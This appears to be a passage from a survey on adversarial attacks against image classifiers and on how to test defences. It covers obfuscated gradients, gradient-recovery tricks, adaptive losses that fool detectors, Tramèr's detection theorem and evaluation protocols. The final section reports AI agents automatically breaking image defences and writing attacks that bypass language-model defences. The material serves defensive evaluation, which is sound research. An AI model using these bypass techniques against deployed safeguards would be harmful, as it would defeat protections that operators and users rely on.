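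Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 images to check whether the original class was still recognisable. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. No recovery method can be expected to identify the original class of an image that people now see as something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent. However, the human judgements came from only three people, who all knew the project.

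Attacks on the remaining images may leave stronger clues than before, because part of the class pattern returns when the attacker can reach only a few classes. Hou and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with extra emphasis on pairs of classes that are easily confused, but PGD still made it label 30.6 per cent of dogs as cats. A robust classifier also leaves the attacker less room for a large confidence margin, so a score-gap detector or a re-attack might work better on it than on an ordinary classifier. This is an inference from the geometry, and none of these papers tests it with randomly drawn classes.

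### Changes outside the budget

Robust accuracy at one budget doesn't guarantee robust accuracy at a larger one or under another norm. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet model only against $L_\infty$ attacks. It kept 70.4 per cent accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 2, almost the same as its $L_\infty$ result, but only 46.7 per cent at an $L_1$ budget of 75, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal.

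An attacker can also generate new images instead of making small changes to existing ones. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time.

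That result is not as bad as it sounds, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture. Whenever one agreed with a person, the other didn't, so their average agreement had to be 50 per cent. The result does show that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. A detector might still flag such a picture as unusual, but recovery in the usual sense is impossible because there was never an original image.

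### The cost on ordinary images

Robust classifiers are less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with standard ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this accuracy averaged 12.0 points below that of the best standard model and 7.6 points below that of a standard model of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. About half of the design comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

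The newest robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues' classifier gets 95.76 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.50 per cent for the best standard model in Bunzel's data, so it makes about 42 errors per thousand images instead of 5. If every error is equally bad and the standard model always fails under attack, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 4.8 per cent of inputs are adversarial. The same calculation for Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model gives about 9 per cent.

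A detector could reduce this loss of accuracy by sending only suspicious images to the robust classifier. Suppose it flags 5 per cent of ordinary images and catches 95 per cent of attacked ones. The two CIFAR-10 models combined would then have about 99.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 71 per cent on attacked ones. But any attacked image that gets past the detector goes to the standard model, whose robust accuracy is zero. The 71 per cent therefore holds only if the detector still catches 95 per cent of attacked images when the attacker knows about it.

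## How should a defence against random untargeted attacks be tested?

Testers should attack the complete defence with full knowledge of how it works. Many published defences looked strong only because their designers had tested them with attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Testers should target the wrong class that is easiest to reach as well as random ones, and report separately how often the defence detects an attack and how often it recovers the original class.

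### The record since 2017

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. According to *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018), the only one that still looked promising afterwards used dropout, which switches off random neurons. Some of the ten failed even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Carlini and colleagues consider resisting such an attacker the bare minimum for a defence, and ask researchers not to cite the 2017 study as a reason to test only against unaware attackers.

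A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attacker's gradient was missing, random or useless, although adversarial examples still existed. New attacks beat six of these defences completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

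| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Image transformations such as quilting, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* bypassed thirteen newer defences in 2020, including Roth and colleagues' noise test. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that had been bypassed. The true number of weak defences is probably much higher, because few people re-test published defences. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-tested earlier ones.

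### Getting a usable gradient

Random resizing is a defence that can block an attack without making the classifier robust. It resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker who computes the gradient for one combination gets a perturbation that may fail on another.

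The designers tried an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left the 32.8 per cent accuracy in the table. They dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". But the attacker doesn't need to cover every combination. If $t$ is a random transformation and $r$ the class the attacker wants, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, and a few fresh samples at each step estimate it:

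$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(x), r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(t_i(x), r)$$

Each estimate is rough, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps. Against another defence, which randomly drops neurons, ten samples per step were enough to bring accuracy to zero. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step.

Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on the resizing defence as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They also drew a random target class for every ImageNet image, so the attack was in effect a random untargeted one, and it reached the drawn class every time.

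Other defences leave no gradient at all. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2, so that 0.47 becomes 0.4. Changing 0.47 to 0.48 has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the rounding step normally, but compute the gradient as if the step had left the pixel alone. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, this means using

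$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

If the classifier's gradient at the rounded value of 0.4 shows that brightening the pixel would help the attack, the attacker keeps raising the pixel's original value from 0.47 in small steps. Once it passes 0.5, the defence rounds it to 0.6 and the classifier receives a different input. The approximation is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps. The attacker has to keep the real rounding in the forward calculation. Athalye and colleagues found that using an approximation in both the forward and backward calculations worked far less well or failed completely.

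The same substitution works on defences that clean an image through a long series of steps, such as PixelDefend. A gradient computed through the whole series tends to vanish or explode, but the attacker can avoid this by computing the gradient as if the series returned the image unchanged.

Certain test results suggest that a defence has blocked the gradient and that the attack needs repair:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
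- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with it.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.

Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, showed one of these signs in its original evaluation. A white-box attack left accuracy at 80 per cent, but adversarial examples made on a different model lowered it to 67 per cent.

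### Fooling every part of the defence at once

A defence that recovers the original class usually has a classifier, a detector and a recovery step. Testing each part with examples made against the classifier alone reveals little. If $D(x')$ is the detector's score and the detector flags anything above $\phi$, an informed attacker who has drawn class $r$ can minimise

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq r} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_r,\; -\kappa\Big) + \lambda \max\big(D(x') - \phi,\; 0\big)$$

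The first term is the Carlini–Wagner loss with $r$ as the target. The second term stops falling once the example passes the detector. The weight $\lambda$ balances them, though the attacks that beat the trapdoor defence worked better when they switched between the two aims.

The attacker can also exploit the recovery step. Even when the detector catches an adversarial example, the defence still makes an error if it "recovers" the wrong class. If the defence recovers the class by re-attacking the image, for instance, the attacker could add a term to the original attack's objective that puts a decoy class in second place. Testers should therefore score the defence's final answer.

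Researchers sometimes test newer detectors from the start against attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used four such attacks to evaluate their method for moving a detector to a new network.

An attacker who knows everything about how a defence works still can't predict its random choices. Carlini and colleagues let a defence keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from queries. Noise drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but the test should assume the attacker knows that the detector exists. A fixed threshold is a poor secret because an attacker can find it by trial and error.

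Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi tested a defence that falls between these cases. It answers each query with a network drawn at random from a pool. Their attacker knew one network in the pool perfectly but not the others. The tests used targeted and untargeted attacks, with $\kappa$ raised to make them stronger. An attacker with full knowledge would average the loss over the whole pool, as with random resizing.

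### Why random targets are not enough

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. It reported 27.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models released with the code. The designers replied that their figures came from different models, which they had not released.

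When the attack aimed for a random target class on each image, it reached that class 98.6 per cent of the time and left 0.6 per cent of images correctly classified. An attack that accepted any wrong class left 0.1 per cent correctly classified.

Most of the drop came from running the attack for longer. The released test code took 20 steps. Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000, and found that 100 already lowered accuracy considerably. Counting any wrong class as a success lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point, because the classifier had almost no robustness left.

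The choice of target matters much more on a partly robust classifier. If an attack with one randomly drawn target per image succeeds on 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent, depending on how many wrong classes the attack can reach from each vulnerable image. With the same result on ImageNet, robust accuracy could be as low as zero.

Attacks on ImageNet often use random targets, which is reasonable because an attack that produces only trivial errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, isn't very impressive. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend random targets for showing that an attack is strong. They also say that a defender's harder task is to withstand an attack that accepts any error. The designers of logit pairing used the recommendation to justify training on targeted examples, and they tested their defence only against targeted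 attacks.

Testers can also miss errors if they count only the images that end up in the target class. In Engstrom and colleagues' random-target test, about 0.8 per cent of images ended up in neither the target class nor the correct one, and such a tester would count those errors as successes for the defence. The share can be much larger when the attacker works on a substitute model.

Carlini and colleagues advise running both targeted and untargeted attacks and keeping the worst result for each image. AutoAttack does this, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses a similar idea to test the attacks themselves. Its AttackBench system gives every attack the same computation budget, then compares each one with the best result any attack achieved at that perturbation size.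 This helps researchers identify weak attacks before relying on them to test a defence.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a defender with unlimited computing time can turn a detector that works up to a distance $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. So although detection only requires a yes or no answer, it is closer in difficulty to recovery than it seems.

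Call a detector robust on an image if it accepts the unaltered image with the right label and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image $\hat x$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return that label.

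Suppose an attacker has moved the original image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$. The detector never accepts an image with a wrong label within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the answer is right. A similar argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

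Conversely, a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be converted into a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$, which rejects an image if the classifier gives any other image within $\varepsilon/2$ a different label. This conversion reduces accuracy, because the detector is guaranteed to accept only those ordinary images on which the classifier is robust.

Nobody could run these searches exactly. With $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to four grey levels either way in the search, which leaves roughly $10^{2931}$ images to check. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and a detector could still be useful because it is fast.

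Tramèr uses the result to judge whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. The classifier built from the detector needs no more training data than the detector did, but it needs a huge amount of computation to classify an image. Nobody knows how to use that extra computation to make a classifier robust. The test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested used up to 407 times the usual computation and gained little or no robustness. So a detector whose results imply a classifier with record-breaking robustness deserves as much suspicion as the classifier would.

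The check takes three published numbers. Robust accuracy with detection is at least

$$1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors})$$

For example, a CIFAR-10 detector with 5 per cent of each at 8/255 has a claim of 85 per cent, which implies a classifier with 85 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier in Tramèr's data reached 79 per cent. That benchmark is several years old, and classifiers trained on synthetic images now do better, so the check now needs current figures.

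Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any known at the time. Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector, for example, implied a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30 per cent. Tramèr's main explanation is that most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Proven results fit the theorem much better. One classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255, and one detector has 37 per cent at 8/255.

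A claim can pass the check and still be false. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two detectors that passed, with an implied accuracy of 66 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the best classifier. Attackers still reduced its detection rate to zero by copying the scores of ordinary images.

A defence that returns the correct class of an attacked image is itself a robust classifier, so its claims can be compared with those of other robust classifiers without halving the perturbation budget. Roth and colleagues' correction step gave 89.5 per cent accuracy under an $L_\infty$ attack. If that held for every attack at 8/255, the budget Tramèr lists for the defence, it would beat the best adversarially trained classifiers of recent years by about 15 percentage points. That comparison would have raised suspicion about the defence, even though its detection claim did not.

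A defender who promises protection only against attacks towards a random wrong class can avoid the theorem only if the promise allows the attack to succeed for some draws of that class. A detector that stops the attacker whichever class is drawn stops every attack within the budget, so the theorem applies in full.

### Three attackers and a rising margin

A suitable test for a defence against random untargeted attacks needs at least three attackers. They differ in how they choose the wrong class:

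- **Nearest class.** The attacker accepts any error, and also tries each wrong class in turn where the dataset is small enough. This measures the worst case.
- **Uniform random class.** The attacker draws one of the $K-1$ wrong classes with equal probability. The tester records failed draws and repeats the test with redrawing, because redrawing under a tight budget brings back part of the class pattern.
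- **Least revealing class.** The attacker knows which classes are within reach and chooses among them so that the label gives away as little as possible.

The third attacker is the same as the second if every wrong class is within reach and all originals are equally common, because no other choice then leaks less than a uniform draw. When some classes are out of reach, a fixed choice can hide more than a random one. Suppose there are as many dogs as cats, and the attacker can turn a dog into a deer or a horse, but a cat only into a deer. If the attacker draws evenly for dogs, half of them become horses, and every horse must have been a dog. The defender's best guess of the original class is then right 75 per cent of the time. If the attacker turns every dog into a deer, the best guess is right only 50 per cent of the time.

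The tester should run each attacker with increasing values of the confidence margin $\kappa$. Logits have different scales on different networks, so the tester can set $\kappa$ as a multiple of the typical score gap of ordinary images, for instance 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. A larger margin isn't always better for the attacker, because some detectors flag examples that are too confident, so the tester should judge the defence by its worst result over all the margins.

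Testing three attackers with six margins on 1,000 images takes 18,000 attacks. At 1,000 steps each, that requires about as many gradient calculations as 360 passes through CIFAR-10's training images. A defence that uses randomness needs perhaps ten or twenty times as many. A research group can manage this much computation, though designing the right loss for each defence takes more effort than running the attacks.

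The defender should also know exactly how the attacker chooses classes. A confusion table built from one attack can fail on another simply because it is out of date. To measure what the label reveals, the tester should build the table from one set of attacked images and test it on a second set from the same attacker.

### What to measure

| Measure | Compare it with |
|---|---|
| Recovery accuracy | A blind guess, $1/(K-1)$: 11.1% for ten classes, 0.1% for a thousand |
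| Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate | The false-alarm rate itself, which a detector that guesses would match |
| Mutual information between wrong and original class | $\log_2 \frac{K}{K-1}$: 0.15 bits for ten classes, 0.0014 for a thousand |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, with the defence running | The classifier without the defence |
| Final accuracy on attacked images | The best adversarially trained classifier at the same budget |

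For attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation, such as Kwon and colleagues' original one, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distortion instead of the success rate. A defence that doubles the perturbation needed to hide the original class is an improvement, even if the attacker still succeeds every time.

With 1,000 attacked images, chance moves a ten-class recovery rate by about one point either way, so 12 per cent is no evidence of recovery. Mutual information needs more care, because a small sample makes even a flat confusion table look uneven, which inflates the estimate. The inflation is about 0.05 bits for 1,000 attacks on ten classes. With a thousand classes, it would be more than half a bit even after a million attacks, far larger than the true figure for a uniform draw. Recovery accuracy on fresh images is therefore the more reliable measure on ImageNet.

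The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is a better measure than a single AUC, which averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Tramèr had to leave out detectors evaluated only by AUC, because an AUC alone gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. The false-alarm rate also determines whether a detector is useful when attacks are rare.

Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and falsely flags 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 530 is real. Suppose also that the classifier was right on 95 per cent of ordinary inputs. A defence that changes the label of every flagged input then corrects at most 95 errors and creates about 47,500.

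For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. CIFAR-10's test set is too small to confirm such a rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on any of the 10,000 images, that would show only that the rate is probably below 0.03 per cent.

### What designers and attackers have tested

The table applies the protocol to the main defences so far, counting tests by other researchers as well as by the designers.

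| Defence | Random wrong class | Larger margin | Attacker who knew the defence | Recovery of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC, which uses only the wrong label | Yes, no better than a blind guess | In part | A random draw is enough to beat it | Yes |
| Score-gap detector | Perhaps, since the targets may have followed a fixed rule | No | No | No |
| Noise test | Chosen classes, in later tests | Yes, in a later test | Yes, and detection fell to zero | Yes, but not against the attacks that beat it |
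| Re-attack by Morimoto and colleagues | Only second- to fifth-ranked classes | No | No | Yes |
| Trapdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the detector caught none | No |
| Blacklight, which compares queries | Yes | Not relevant | Yes, and most attacks succeeded | No |
| Adversarial training by Bartoldson and colleagues | All nine wrong classes | Covered by the budget | Yes | Yes, 73.71% robust accuracy |

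Adversarial training is the only defence here that has kept most of its claimed strength through every relevant test. Among the defences that rely on a clue in the finished example, the noise test and the trapdoors were tested most thoroughly, and both failed. The good recovery rates for re-attack were measured against an attacker who doesn't expect it. None of the studies reports recovery accuracy when classes are drawn uniformly, the margin rises and the attacker is informed.

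### Letting AI agents do the attacking

Breaking a defence used to take an expert days or weeks, which helps explain why so few researchers re-test other people's work. AI agents could change that, and AutoAdvExBench measures how well they can break image defences without help.

To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images to attack. It breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original level.

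The agent works through four tasks, and the counts show where the best one in the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck on the 51 real implementations:

1. Run the defence on an image and get its output. It managed this for 31.
2. Make the defence differentiable, so that it gives a usable gradient. It managed this for 22.
3. Run the one-step FGSM attack. This worked for 13.
4. Extend it to a many-step attack. This broke 11, or about 21 per cent.

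The agent failed on 29 of the 51 defences before it could attack them. It couldn't get 20 running in the required form, most often because they altered the input in complicated ways, and it couldn't make another nine differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Failures at later stages came from obfuscated gradients, which the agents didn't recognise or couldn't repair. The best agent broke 75 per cent of the simplified versions. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

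The version published in July, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports faster progress. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 per cent of the real defences, and a group of agents together broke 37 per cent. The group broke 87 per cent of the simplified ones.

These figures describe models from the first half of 2025, and they probably understate what current agents can do. Later work is consistent with this. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, asked agents to write and run four specified attacks on medical prediction models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 18 of their runs. The agents had pseudocode to follow, so this shows that they can carry out an audit reliably, but it is weak evidence that they can find a new way round a defence.

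*Claudini* (2026) tested more directly whether agents can invent attacks. It found that they could write attack algorithms against language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining and tuning those methods. It argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested against such automated attacks. Language-model defences also need stronger tests, since *The Attacker Moves Second* bypassed 12 of them, most more than 90 per cent of the time.

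An agent is already a cheap first test for image defences. If it breaks the defence, the designers can look for the flaw before publishing. Carlini and colleagues caution that an agent's success in the benchmark isn't a definitive break, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings for it. A failed attempt is even weaker evidence, because an old software library may have stopped the agent.
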